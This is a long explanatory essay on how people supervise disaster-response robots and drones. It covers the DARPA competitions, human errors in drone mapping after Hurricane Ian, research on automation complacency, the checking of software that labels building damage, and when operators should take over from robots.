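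Finally, even the autonomous missions needed an operator. The object detector raised so many false alarms that a person had to confirm every find in both conditions. In the directed missions, the operator could also correct an object's type or position, which the rules forbade in the autonomous ones. One operator credited at least one point to such a correction. The experiment therefore mainly measures the value of telling robots where to go, but it also includes a small benefit from better reporting.

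Expert direction probably helps when robots get stuck or overlook an area, and adds little otherwise. The experiment is too small to support 11 per cent as a general estimate.

### Whether more autonomy is the answer

The teams had good reasons to regard the lone supervisor as the bottleneck. Agha and colleagues reached this conclusion about CoSTAR. Sriganesh and colleagues quote Timothy Chung, who analysed the final with colleagues, as calling the human teammate "often the critical performance limiter". CERBERUS's operator errors and MARBLE's three missed objects also support this view.

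But DARPA had created this bottleneck by allowing only one supervisor. A fire brigade can assign a second person to watch the video. The competition showed that one person could not do everything, but not whether better software or a second person would help more. To find out, researchers would have to compare one supervisor whose robots are more autonomous with two supervisors whose robots are less autonomous. The later system by Sriganesh and colleagues supports several operators and lets one of them lock a robot so that the others cannot send it conflicting commands.

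Murphy's point about remote presence is more fundamental, because autonomy cannot replace a person when the purpose of the mission is for that person to look. The Subterranean Challenge did not test such missions. DARPA told the teams in advance which kinds of object to look for, and CERBERUS trained its detector on about 40,000 labelled examples of them. Nobody could have trained a detector this way to find the remains in the steel beam at the World Trade Center. Similarly, an engineer looking for the slab that holds up all the others may not know what it looks like until she sees it.

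Even in the competition, having a person watch the robots' video helped a good deal. MARBLE's robots reported 11 of the team's 18 objects without help. The supervisor corrected the positions of two more and found the remaining five, which the software had missed, in the video. The team had not originally planned for live video and added it late.

For many missions, both positions can be right. An engineer who wants to inspect a cracked column on the third floor doesn't need to steer the robot up the stairs herself, and if software does the driving, she can give more attention to the inspection. The disagreement is about how much of disaster work consists of tasks that somebody can specify beforehand. Tasks on a course full of known objects are the easiest to specify, and a first look into a collapsed building is the hardest.

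### Responses up to late 2026

Ground robots in real disasters have changed much less than those in the competition. Sriganesh and colleagues cite the snake robots used after the 2017 earthquake in Mexico as an example of traditional teleoperation. Responders still teleoperated their snake robots after the Venezuelan earthquake of June 2026. Firefighting robots also work by remote control, as did the robot at the German chemical plant.

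Drones have moved further toward autonomy, and many now map a site on their own. Mapping suits autonomous flight because a person can specify the whole flight before take-off and the open air above a disaster contains few obstacles.

These are only a few cases, and nobody keeps a full count of how crews control their robots. They fit Murphy's view, since a snake robot in rubble is mainly used to let somebody look. But other causes, such as cost, would produce the same pattern. Directed autonomy helps most with several robots, and a fleet of four ground robots costs between $200,000 and $600,000. Few rescue teams can afford that for equipment they seldom use.

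The robots in the final were also far from ready for rubble. MARBLE's robots explored only about half of the course. The team had set their dimensions cautiously in the planning software, so the robots avoided some low or narrow passages that they might have fitted through. Most passages in a collapsed building are low or narrow. Two of the four robots were out of action before the 40th minute, one with a hardware fault and the other after slipping on a rock. A competition team can accept such losses if the remaining robots keep scoring, but a robot that falls in a stairwell may block the rescuers behind it.

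Autonomous ground robots may come into regular use sooner in the long clean-up after a disaster than in the first days. Japan, for example, plans to use AI-controlled robots at Fukushima. With no survivors to rescue, engineers there have years to map the rooms, install antennas and repeat a task until it works.

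## Watching drones that fly themselves

A drone that maps a disaster area usually flies the route by itself, and the pilot's main job is to notice if something goes wrong. The fullest record of how well pilots do this comes from Florida after Hurricane Ian in 2022. Murphy and colleagues reviewed the logs of 34 missions and found at least one human error in 31 of them.

### The Hurricane Ian missions

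The 34 missions ran from 29 September to 2 October. The daily figures in *Quantitative Data Analysis* (Manzini, Murphy and Merrick, 2023) add up to 215 flights. The pilots came from fire, police, university and insurance teams. They all flew drones in their ordinary work and had trained or served together at earlier incidents.

On inspection missions, for example of a bridge, the pilot steered by hand using the camera view and brought back photographs and video. On mapping missions, software flew the drone and took the pictures. Squads flew autonomously on 20 missions and manually on 17. Three missions used both methods and are included in both counts.

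Four missions produced nothing usable. Of the other 30, only three had no recorded error. The logs contain 51 errors in all. Murphy and colleagues report how many missions had misnamed files but not how many naming errors there were, so the table's figure of 33 naming errors comes from subtracting the other errors from 51.

| Error | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Files misnamed or in the wrong format | 33 | Data managers had to work out what the files showed and rename them |
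| Flight-data file not switched on | 10 | No convenient record of where the drone had flown |
| Camera tilted by a software bug | 3 | Three missions without usable pictures |
| Map flown by hand instead of by software | 2 | One unusable map and one poor one |
| Survey that nobody had requested | 1 | Wasted time |
| Video recording not switched on | 1 | One mission without data |
| Missing video overlooked after landing | 1 | The squad left without noticing the loss |

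Of the 51 errors, 13 occurred in preparation, three in flight and 35 after landing. By activity, 35 were procedure-based and 16 were skill-based. Five errors, all skill-based, ended a mission, but none of the 51 damaged a drone.

Most of the errors were filing errors. Without them, 18 of the 34 missions would have had no recorded errors. Misnamed files caused delay because the data managers had to rename a whole day's files just before the commander's evening planning. But a misnamed folder is a much smaller failure than a lost day of mapping, and the total of 51 counts them equally.

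Autonomous flights had 26 errors and manual flights had 25. Murphy and colleagues conclude that neither style is inherently more prone to error. The similarity is weak evidence about the flying itself, since a squad can misname files after either kind of flight. Three of the 20 autonomous missions and one of the 17 manual ones produced nothing usable, but those numbers are too small to compare.

### The tilted camera

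The three failed autonomous missions were on three successive days, starting on 30 September. The camera has to point straight down to take pictures for a map, but after take-off, a bug in the software that controlled the flight and the camera moved it out of position. The drone still flew the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless for mapping. Each failure meant losing a day's data on a large area the commander particularly wanted to see.

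The pilot could have seen the fault, because the live camera picture was on screen throughout the flight. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the pilots had no "meaningful supervisory control". They also suspect that the pilots over-trusted the drone, relying on it more than its reliability warranted. A pilot who saw the drone following its route may have assumed that the camera was working too.

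The 2023 account, which shares two authors with the later study, describes the episode differently. Manzini and colleagues list the bug as a technological failure, attribute it to one squad and two missions, and put the camera angle at about 45 degrees. They also report that the fault was repeatable and that the drone was taken out of service after attempts to fix it failed.

The angle matters because Murphy and colleagues call the fault obvious by comparing a view straight down with a view of the horizon. At 45 degrees the screen would still be full of roofs and streets, so the fault would be harder to spot. The attempted repair matters more, because it means somebody noticed the fault at some point. Murphy and colleagues describe the human error both as failing to recognise the fault and as failing to fly again with other available software. A pilot who never noticed the tilt needed a better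 way of monitoring the camera, while one who noticed but couldn't correct it needed technical help or a backup plan. Neither account records when anyone noticed.

### Other reasons a pilot might miss it

Fatigue is one possible explanation. Squads were on call from sunrise to sunset, and Texas A&M Engineering's *Flying drones during disasters may be dangerously fatiguing* (2019) reports that researchers wanted disaster drone pilots to have rest breaks like those of airline pilots. But the first camera failure came on just the second day of flying, so accumulated fatigue explains it less well than the other two.

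The display may also have contributed. It showed the picture but gave no warning, so the pilot had to think to check the camera and know what the picture should look like. She also had to watch for crewed aircraft, which kept entering the area, and squads often had to pause their flights.

Lack of practice is a third possible explanation. Most squads used the mapping software less often than they flew by hand. A pilot who seldom makes maps might see a slanting view of a street and not realise that it would ruin the map.

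These explanations predict different behaviour. An over-trusting pilot wouldn't look at the camera picture, while an unpractised one would look but notice nothing wrong. A tired pilot might do either, and more often as the days went by. The logs don't record where anyone looked, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### Why people monitor automation badly

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, is the classic account of the problem. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not automate. One of those tasks is watching for failures, which Bainbridge said people do badly for two reasons. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. And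 if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and from more information, the person can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Neither reason fits the tilted camera well. Anyone who knows that the camera should point down can check whether it does, and the fault appeared soon after take-off, so spotting it did not take half an hour of vigilance. A look at the picture once the drone had started its route would have been enough. (A check on the ground would not, because the camera moved later.)

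Another of Bainbridge's points, that "automatic systems should fail obviously", fits better. The pilot would probably have noticed if the drone had failed to take off or had left its route. Instead, the most visible part of the system worked perfectly while another part spoiled the mission.

When people don't check automation enough, psychologists call it complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to measure its effect on performance. Forty people used a flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose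 system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

When the participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A pilot who has to look out for helicopters while the drone maps a beach is in that position. It may be sensible for her to watch the sky more closely than the camera, and the word "complacency" makes this sound more careless than it is.

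*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) comes closest to testing the suspicion that trust spreads from one part of a system to another. In the study, 96 people monitored three automated displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. They divided their attention about equally among the three, and their success at catching failures hardly varied with reliability. The researchers infer that people trust such a system as a whole. Participants also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The tilted camera was like a miss, because nothing alerted the pilots to it. But the parallel with over-trust is only partial, because the participants kept looking at all three displays, whereas the pilots, in Murphy's interpretation, neglected one.

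A good record can also delay suspicion. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. At first the aid was right 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had got worse. After 100 inspections, the fall needed for a 50 per cent chance of a report was 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75 per cent and 4.6 points if it had started at 90.

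Part of this difference comes from false reports. The published coefficients imply that, when nothing had changed, a typical participant reported a failure about 31 per cent of the time with the poorer aid and 9 per cent with the better one. After a ten-point fall, the figures were 91 and 94 per cent, practically the same. A good record therefore made people slow to suspect a small decline but not a large one. The bug at Hurricane Ian spoiled every picture, so this result gives little reason to blame the drone's earlier reliability. Participants also checked every item and knew that the aid might get worse, so they were more alert than a pilot who expects a routine flight.

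Eye tracking might eventually separate the competing explanations. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 young volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The autopilot made a significant change every 8 to 92 seconds, and the volunteers judged whether it was correct. They reacted more slowly after longer waits. They looked around less after long waits and late in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and other eye movements helped to tell the two conditions apart. An eye-tracking camera on a drone controller might show whether a pilot was losing alertness or had stopped attending to the flight. The method is still far from ready for use on a beach after a hurricane, because this was a small laboratory study.

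These results don't mean that squads should go back to flying maps by hand, since the two squads that did so at Hurricane Ian produced the poor map and the unusable one. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed.

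### Why training and reminders did not work

The filing errors are puzzling because the squads had plenty of instruction. Each had been through an exercise or deployment in the past 12 months that taught the rules for naming and checking data. The task force leader went over the rules again at the start, and every mission came with a slip of paper showing the expected format.

Murphy and colleagues think the rules clashed with the squads' habits. Each agency's pilots name and deliver files their own way all year, then have to use somebody else's system for a few days at a disaster. Some squads were also not used to checking the data before leaving the site. Manufacturers' checklists mostly cover safe flying, and a squad that streams live video of a house fire has no files to check afterwards.

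Timing probably made things worse. Squads received the slip of paper at the morning briefing but had to label the files at the end of the day, when most were visibly tired and wanted to eat and recharge their equipment. They may also have had little feedback. The data managers corrected the names themselves, so a squad could repeat a mistake the next day without knowing it.

The change over time is harder to interpret. Skill-based errors fell from five on the first day to three on the fourth, while procedure-based errors went from five to one, then to 16 and 13. Murphy and colleagues would have expected squads to get used to new rules, and suggest that fatigue may explain why they did not. But the workforce had also changed, with five organisations flying on the second day and ten on the third. The police squads have no recorded errors on the first two days and 16 on the third, so many of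 them may only just have started. Separating fatigue from inexperience would require tracking each squad from its own first day.

### How much the logs can show

The logs mostly record errors that affected the files, so the count of three errors in flight doesn't show that the pilots flew almost faultlessly. That count even leaves out the tilted camera. For autonomous missions, the published tables list no errors in the flight phase and put all four skill-based errors under preparation. The three camera errors must be among those four. Murphy and colleagues argue that they were failures to monitor the drone. If so, they belong in the flight phase, which would then have six errors, and preparation would have ten.

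Whether these count as human errors depends on the question. Somebody wrote the faulty software, and the pilot failed to catch its effect. A researcher studying supervision has good reason to count the pilot's failure. But doing so could mislead a reader who wants to know why missions failed. If the bug is counted as a technical fault, human error alone ended one of 34 missions instead of four.

Such choices can produce defensible counts of human failure as far apart as two and 51 for the same hurricane. The 2023 account covers the whole week of flying but lists only two human failures, the unrequested survey and a map flown by hand. It leaves out misnamed files and counts a drone's indoor collision with an overhead obstacle as a technological failure, even though pilots flew that type of search by camera view.

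The causes are also inferred, because the logs do not record what a squad intended. The label "human error" leaves out the problems people fixed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variability in human performance as a liability, because many safety measures depend on people adapting. At Hurricane Ian, data managers could correct 46 of the 51 errors, and their improvised repairs are a large part of why 30 missions succeeded.

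Nobody seems to have produced a better count since. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe a May 2026 exercise that trained 23 drone teams. They name pilot error as a known problem, but did not think collecting data on it was feasible during the deployments they compare with the exercise.

### Checking the pictures as well as the flight

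Murphy and colleagues recommend treating a drone as part of a process that ends with a decision, so its software should help with preparation and delivery as well as flight. They think an assistant that helps the pilot configure the drone, reminds her of the mission's requirements and helps with troubleshooting may be worth more than greater autonomy in the air. Preparation is a sensible place to start, since *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025), a survey, lists mission planning and entering settings such as altitude among the points where human errors often arise.

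For a mapping mission, such an assistant could work like this:

1. Before take-off, the squad selects the mission from the day's list. The software sets the camera to point straight down, switches on recording and any extra files, and shows the pilot what it has set.
2. After the first few pictures, it compares the camera's actual angle with the planned one. If they differ, it pauses the flight and tells the pilot why.
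3. After landing, it checks that the pictures exist, are sharp and cover the whole area. The squad can still fly again if they don't.
4. It names the files from the mission list.

In principle, these steps would deal with 48 of the 51 errors in the table, all except the hand-flown maps and the unrequested survey. The actual number would be lower, because software has faults and squads override it. No one has tested such an assistant at a disaster.

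Bainbridge's paper supports the second and third steps. It recommends checking the effects of an operator's actions rather than the actions themselves, unless the actions have to follow a fixed sequence, because there may be several good ways to reach a result. It also notes that people controlling a process by hand often correct their mistakes within seconds because they see the results. When they set up automatic equipment, they may get no such feedback, and then they make the same kinds of error.

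Some faults show up only in the finished product. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a squad reduced the resolution of a map to send it over a weak connection, and the software that labels damaged buildings could not reliably label the coarse image. The drone and its camera had worked properly, so no check of the flight could have found the problem. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* that they judged the labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the software on the full-resolution map, 82.6 per cent of the labels were different.

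People made that check, and the group now plans to have the software flag doubtful results. Where the check happens also matters, because the squad may have packed up by the time someone elsewhere finds a tilted picture. At the 2026 exercise, uploading a map took about an hour even though the networks were intact, and the data manager who inspected the results knew nothing about the flights. A laptop at the launch site can already join the pictures into a map, so it could also check them.

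Murphy and colleagues also propose tracking errors during a deployment. The data managers logged problems every evening, and the task force leader could have used those entries to warn squads at the next morning's briefing. This may be the easiest remedy. The camera bug ruined missions on three successive days. A warning after the first day, with an instruction to use the other software, might have saved the missions on the next two.

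Automatic tracking could also reveal that a squad was getting tired, and Murphy and colleagues hope that an impersonal count would seem less like criticism. That may be optimistic, since some entries exist only because squads reported their own problems, and they might stop if the count could get them sent home. The leader would also need to compare errors per mission, or the busiest squads would look the worst.

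Every new check is another piece of automation that can fail. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working. A pilot who expects a warning about the camera will probably look at its picture less often, so a silent fault in the warning could leave her worse off than having no warning. The safer design prevents the drone from starting to map until it has a valid reading of the camera angle. A broken sensor would then stop the mission at once, while the squad was still there to deal with it.

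## Checking what the robots report

Software that drives a robot or flies a drone can also interpret the pictures, such as by picking out a backpack in a cave or a damaged roof on a map. Someone then has to check whether the software is right. In the Subterranean Challenge, this was the lone supervisor's second task. After two hurricanes in 2024, researchers checked software that labels damaged buildings, but they had much less to compare its answers against than the supervisor did.

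### From camera to accepted report

In the CSIRO team's system, as Robinson and colleagues describe it, a find went through six steps:

1. A robot's camera photographed an object, and a detector (a program trained on labelled pictures) classified it, for example as a survivor.
2. The robot worked out the object's position on the map that it was building with its laser scanner.
3. Tracking software on the robot merged repeated sightings in the same place into one report.
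4. The robot sent the picture, class and position to a list on the operator's screen.
5. The operator compared the picture with the position on the map and submitted the report if the two agreed.
6. A scoring server checked the class and the five-metre limit on position, then told the operator the result at once.

Even when a robot's picture of an object is correct, the reported location can be wrong, because errors in the robot's estimate of its own position build up as it travels. *CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team combined several robots' maps at the base to improve the positions before reporting them. MARBLE lost a point in the final because it reported an object more than five metres from its actual location.

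The designers also have to choose how strong a match must be before the detector reports it. The CSIRO team set this threshold low because the detector was working in places unlike its training pictures, and a higher threshold would have missed too many objects. The low threshold caused a high rate of false alarms, which would have overwhelmed the operator without the tracking software.

DARPA limited the number of reports to discourage guessing. In the earlier rounds, a team could submit 40 reports for 20 objects. In the final, it could submit 45 for 40 objects according to Robinson and colleagues, or only 40 according to Biggie and colleagues. A team that hoped to find everything could approve at most five wrong reports. The limit was looser in practice because the best teams found 23 objects, which left them at least 17 spare reports. A supervisor could use a spare report to try a different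 position after a rejection. Rescuers have no scoring server to reject a wrong position, and may learn of a mistake only after a crew has dug there.

In MARBLE's final run, the detectors that worked from pictures sent 21 reports, of which 10 were false alarms and five were repeats of objects the team had already scored. The supervisor approved the other six, all correctly. Reports of phones and carbon dioxide were harder to judge. A robot reported its own position whenever the signal passed a threshold, which the team had deliberately set low. Of the four wrong reports that the supervisor submitted, three came from false carbon dioxide readings, which a reviewer can't check by eye as she can a photograph.

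### How long finds waited

In the Brisbane experiment, operators checked finds more slowly when they also had to direct the robots. On average, they reviewed a find 1 minute 43 seconds after it was detected, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots ran alone. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit the report, compared with 31 seconds. A typical find therefore took about twice as long to reach the scoring server.

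Directing the robots may not have been the only reason. Operators could correct reports only in the directed missions, and the autonomous missions always came second, on the same course. Nobody had asked the operators to be quick. One operator submitted some reports very late even when he had no robots to direct, because he was "distracted by robots doing cool things".

Some finds waited much longer than average for review. The published logs include a review time for 88 finds in the directed missions. Half of these waited less than about 75 seconds, but five waited more than five minutes. The longest wait was for a mannequin that a robot detected 43 seconds into the first mission. The operator opened seven later finds before looking at the mannequin's picture at 10 minutes 58 seconds, and submitted the report at 13 minutes 50 seconds.

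That one delay cancelled the benefit of directing the robots for the most important object on the course, the mannequin. On average across the six pairs of missions, directed robots detected the mannequin 54 seconds sooner, but operators opened its picture 17 seconds later. Without the first pair, operators opened the picture sooner in the directed missions.

In another mission, the operator seems to have taken much longer to get to the pictures than to look at them. The robots made six finds between 11:56 and 15:32. The operator opened none of them until 17:00, then went through all six in 48 seconds, mostly newest first. He took almost ten more minutes to submit two of them. The logs don't show when each report reached the base, so poor radio contact may explain part of the delay.

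Such delays could decide the competition, because DARPA broke the tie between CSIRO and CERBERUS in favour of the team that had scored its last object sooner. In a rescue, the order of the list matters more. Showing possible survivors first would not lengthen the review.

### A review queue

A supervisor can quickly fall behind. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that robots send her three candidates a minute and she can review two. After 30 minutes she has received 90 and reviewed 60, so 30 are waiting. If she reviews them in order of arrival, the newest will wait 15 minutes. If she starts with the newest, she will see new candidates quickly but may never get to the oldest.

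Each of these changes would stop the queue from growing, at a different cost:

| Change | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates, if they make up a third of the candidates | Two candidates a minute arrive | Two similar objects lying close together may become one report |
| Add a second reviewer | The reviewers can handle four a minute | Another trained person, and a rule for who takes which candidate |
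| Raise the threshold until a third of the candidates disappear | Two candidates a minute arrive | Nobody ever sees the real objects among those removed |

MARBLE's base computer merged reports of the same type that were within three metres of each other, so it could have treated two neighbouring backpacks as one. Adding a second reviewer speeds up checking only if the reviewers divide the reports between them. If both check every report, they may catch more mistakes but will be no faster.

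Whether the stricter threshold is the worst choice depends on the deadline. Suppose one in five of all candidates is a real object, but only one in ten of those the stricter threshold removes. Over half an hour, the stricter threshold would remove three real objects, while the old one would leave about six in the queue. If the search ends then, the supervisor will have found more with the stricter threshold. If it continues, the supervisor can still reach the six left in the queue under the old threshold, whereas the three removed by the stricter one are lost.

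### Damage assessment after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene hit Florida in August and September 2024, researchers at Texas A&M ran software that labels damaged buildings on maps made from the state team's drone pictures. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes it as the first such system for drone imagery that responders used in a federally declared disaster.

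The software needs a map and the outlines of the buildings on it, which come from a public dataset. It labels every pixel, adds up the labels inside each outline, and assigns each building to one of five classes: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, or un-classified (an outline with no obvious building in it). It processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Members of the research team inspected all the results before sending any to emergency managers.

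The 18 minutes were a small part of the total time. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pictures took about a day to reach the computer after the team heard that a flight had taken place. Many managers then couldn't use the file formats of the results, and the one mapping specialist available during Debby soon had too much to do, so the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

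A less visible problem was that the outlines were often shifted to one side of the buildings in the pictures, so the software judged a strip of garden along with part of a roof. On the map of Dekle Beach, a small coastal community, the researchers made 13 adjustments by hand to line up 46 outlines. Correcting the outlines changed 39.1 per cent of the labels. The researchers had withheld this map's labels during the response because of its low resolution.

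Both results probably come from the same 46 buildings, since 39.1 per cent is 18 of 46 and the 82.6 per cent that changed with resolution is 38 of 46. They show that the software is sensitive to its inputs, but not how often labels would change elsewhere. Manzini, Perali and Murphy describe the 39.1 per cent as a loss of performance, but it is the share of labels that changed. Some may have gone from right to wrong and others from one wrong answer to another. The total of 415 labels also seems to include Dekle Beach, in which case managers received fewer.

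Nobody has published an accuracy figure for the two hurricanes. In an earlier test on 4,092 buildings from four other disasters, the model scored 0.554 on macro F1, which averages the scores for the five classes and penalises both missed buildings and wrongly included ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.175. The researchers trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies, who mainly wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing work. Only one question was about how well the model performed. That left the researchers to check accuracy, and they say they cannot keep overseeing the system if its use spreads.

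In May 2026, a version with a different building model labelled 83.4 per cent of buildings correctly (a micro F1 of 0.834) at the exercise for 23 drone teams. Manzini and colleagues conclude that building assessment is mature. I don't think the score supports this, because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. A program that called every building undamaged could have labelled up to 90 per cent of them correctly.

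The same system marked 35.3 per cent of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5 per cent. On one map it marked nearly 80 per cent as totally damaged, partly because the road lines were out of place and partly because of shadows and dark tar. The researchers judged the road software unfit for use. The mistake was easy to see in towns where no disaster had happened, but after a hurricane a reviewer might believe a figure of 35 per cent.

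Manzini and colleagues therefore want a data manager skilled in machine learning to examine the results, and warn that a quick look is not enough. The emergency managers who download the labels expect them to be correct and have no easy way to spot errors.

### How much people disagree about damage

The software learned from labels made by people, and researchers also score it against such labels. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that appeared in both drone and satellite pictures after three hurricanes. The labellers used the same five classes for both, but the labels differed for at least 29 per cent of the buildings. People working from satellite pictures usually saw less damage. Only the "destroyed" class had about the same number of buildings in both sets of labels.

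Labels from two satellite pictures of the same building differed only 7.4 per cent of the time, so the researchers conclude that ordinary variation cannot explain the gap between satellite and drone labels. That comparison is too favourable to their conclusion, because the review committee looked at all the satellite pictures of a building together and could make their labels consistent, but never saw the drone picture. Even so, the satellite labels lean so strongly towards less damage that careless labelling probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

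*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) counts the changes made to building labels in two rounds of review. Most of the 187 people who made the first labels were high-school students with about seven minutes of instruction, and they typically spent two seconds or less on a building. A single reviewer then checked their work, and a committee checked it again.

| Pictures from | First labels that differ from the committee's | Labels the committee changed after one review |
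|---|---|---|
| Drones | Not preserved | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellites | 36.95% | 20.86% |

One reviewer removed a little under half of the disagreement for aircraft and satellite pictures. When the reviewer changed a label, the committee usually kept the new one (83 per cent of the time for aircraft and 77 per cent for satellites). Most of the labels the committee changed were ones the reviewer had left alone. A supervisor approving a machine's findings is in a similar position, because accepting what is on the screen takes less effort than changing it. The parallel is loose, since these reviewers were checking students' work without the time pressure of a disaster.

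The three kinds of picture also came from different sets of disasters and mostly had different labellers, so resolution may not explain all of the difference between them. And the committee saw the earlier labels before deciding, so it might have disagreed with the reviewers more often if it had labelled the buildings from scratch.

### What to check the reviewer against

In the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA knew where every object was, so a supervisor's approval was either right or wrong. Records of object locations can contain errors, though. In Brisbane, the scoring server had the wrong locations for a few objects, and the researchers had to correct those scores afterwards.

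Official ground inspections are the closest thing to a definitive record of building damage. But privacy rules often prevent agencies from sharing those records, and inspectors use different damage scales, so researchers can't simply match their labels. A committee can show that a reviewer disagrees with her colleagues, but all of them may be wrong if the damage can't be seen from above, as when floodwater ruins the inside of a house but leaves the roof intact.

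Mistakes of this kind have already harmed people. Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the US National Academies of the response to Hurricane Laura in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Agencies there used drone pictures instead of inspections, and people mislabelled the damage. Owners lost houses that could have been repaired, and the agencies refused to use remote inspections again. Because people made these mistakes without any software involved, having a person look at every picture would not have prevented them.

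Inspectors could check the labels by visiting a random sample of buildings and classifying the damage using the software's five classes. If the true error rate were 30 per cent, a sample of 100 buildings would estimate it to within about nine percentage points. The sample has to include buildings labelled undamaged, because nobody is likely to visit those otherwise and the single reviewers' most common mistake was to leave a wrong label unchanged.

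## Deciding when to take over

A supervisor who sees a robot in trouble has to decide whether to intervene, which means correcting, redirecting or taking over a machine that is running by itself. Interventions range from marking a point on a map to steering with a joystick. They can free a stuck robot, but they take time and can cause the loss of a robot that was only delayed.

### The steps of an intervention

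An intervention has five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Notice that something is wrong. At Hurricane Ian, three mapping flights came back useless because nobody dealt with a tilted camera in time. In the Brisbane experiment, an operator told Robinson and colleagues that he had no direct way of knowing that a motor had failed. He found out when he got round to that robot and saw that it hadn't moved.
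2. Understand the problem. The same researchers heard from an operator who thought the robots had picked routes that would leave them too little time. They covered the area quickly.
3. Decide whether to step in, and how far. Asked why he had switched to the joystick, one operator mentioned "panic". The other said that earlier trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood, and that he had wanted to intervene more often.
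4. Act. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a competition run in which an operator triggered the wrong motion. The interface had no protection against dangerous commands.
5. Hand back control. The robot has to carry on from wherever the supervisor leaves it. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, count five cases in which a simulated robot could not find or select its target after a handoff.

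### When stepping in did harm

The clearest case of a harmful takeover comes from an operator on the CSIRO team, who recalled a cave run in which he and a colleague lost confidence in the robots' autonomy and took over by hand. They made the robots roll over, which damaged the hardware. He concluded that he should trust the autonomy, which had also improved since then. This is one person's recollection of a run outside the experiment, and it doesn't include how many robots rolled over or whether they would have got through on their own.

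The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held in California in 2015, provide more evidence of operator error. Teams had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole with a drill and climbing stairs. MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* reports that a couple of the two dozen robots completed the course, while others walked into walls or fell over.

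*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' reports of what went wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, which led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset (a person had to go out and help the robot). The paper's explanation is time pressure. It reports no robot that fell because it was moving too fast, but operators made mistakes when they tried to work quickly. Atkeson and colleagues call operator errors the biggest threat to the robots' stability, but also credit the operators with the robots' good performance.

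*NimbRo Rescue* describes a run in which trying to recover the robot made the problem worse. The robot got tangled in debris, a situation the crew had never practised. They used a lot of time and battery power trying to free it, and the motors overheated, which made the robot even harder to move.

These reports were voluntary, and operators were not the only cause of trouble. Three leading teams, including Atkeson and colleagues' own, had software bugs that testing had not revealed. The finals show that trained operators make serious mistakes under pressure, but not that they should have stepped in less, because there were no fully autonomous robots for comparison. Most teams relied on a person at least to point out objects such as the valve.

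The robots have also changed since 2015. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how IHMC, the team that came second that year, relied on careful direct teleoperation. The team's current humanoid gets through a door automatically in tens of seconds. The operator of such a robot gives fewer commands, and so has fewer chances to give a wrong one, but has to decide more often whether to interrupt.

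Even stopping a robot can do harm. In trials of NASA's humanoid Valkyrie for bomb-disposal work, 14 of 33 timed runs failed, according to *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019). In one failed run, the robot hit a bumper and paused mid-walk, and aborting the rest of the walk made it fall.

### When stepping in helped

Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, was the only one at the 2015 finals to try every task without a fall or a reset. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the team separated stopping the robot from taking it over. Software estimated any outside force on the robot and worked out where its weight was heading. When that point came too close to the edge of the area its feet covered, the software froze the current movement but kept the balance control running. An operator could then study the situation and steer the robot back to safety.

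The freeze prevented two falls at the finals. In one, a forearm failed during the drill task, wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. On the first day, people caught a problem themselves when a foot came down across two concrete blocks. They stopped the robot, worked out a recovery and continued the walk. They had time partly because the robot took only one step every four seconds and could pause at any point.

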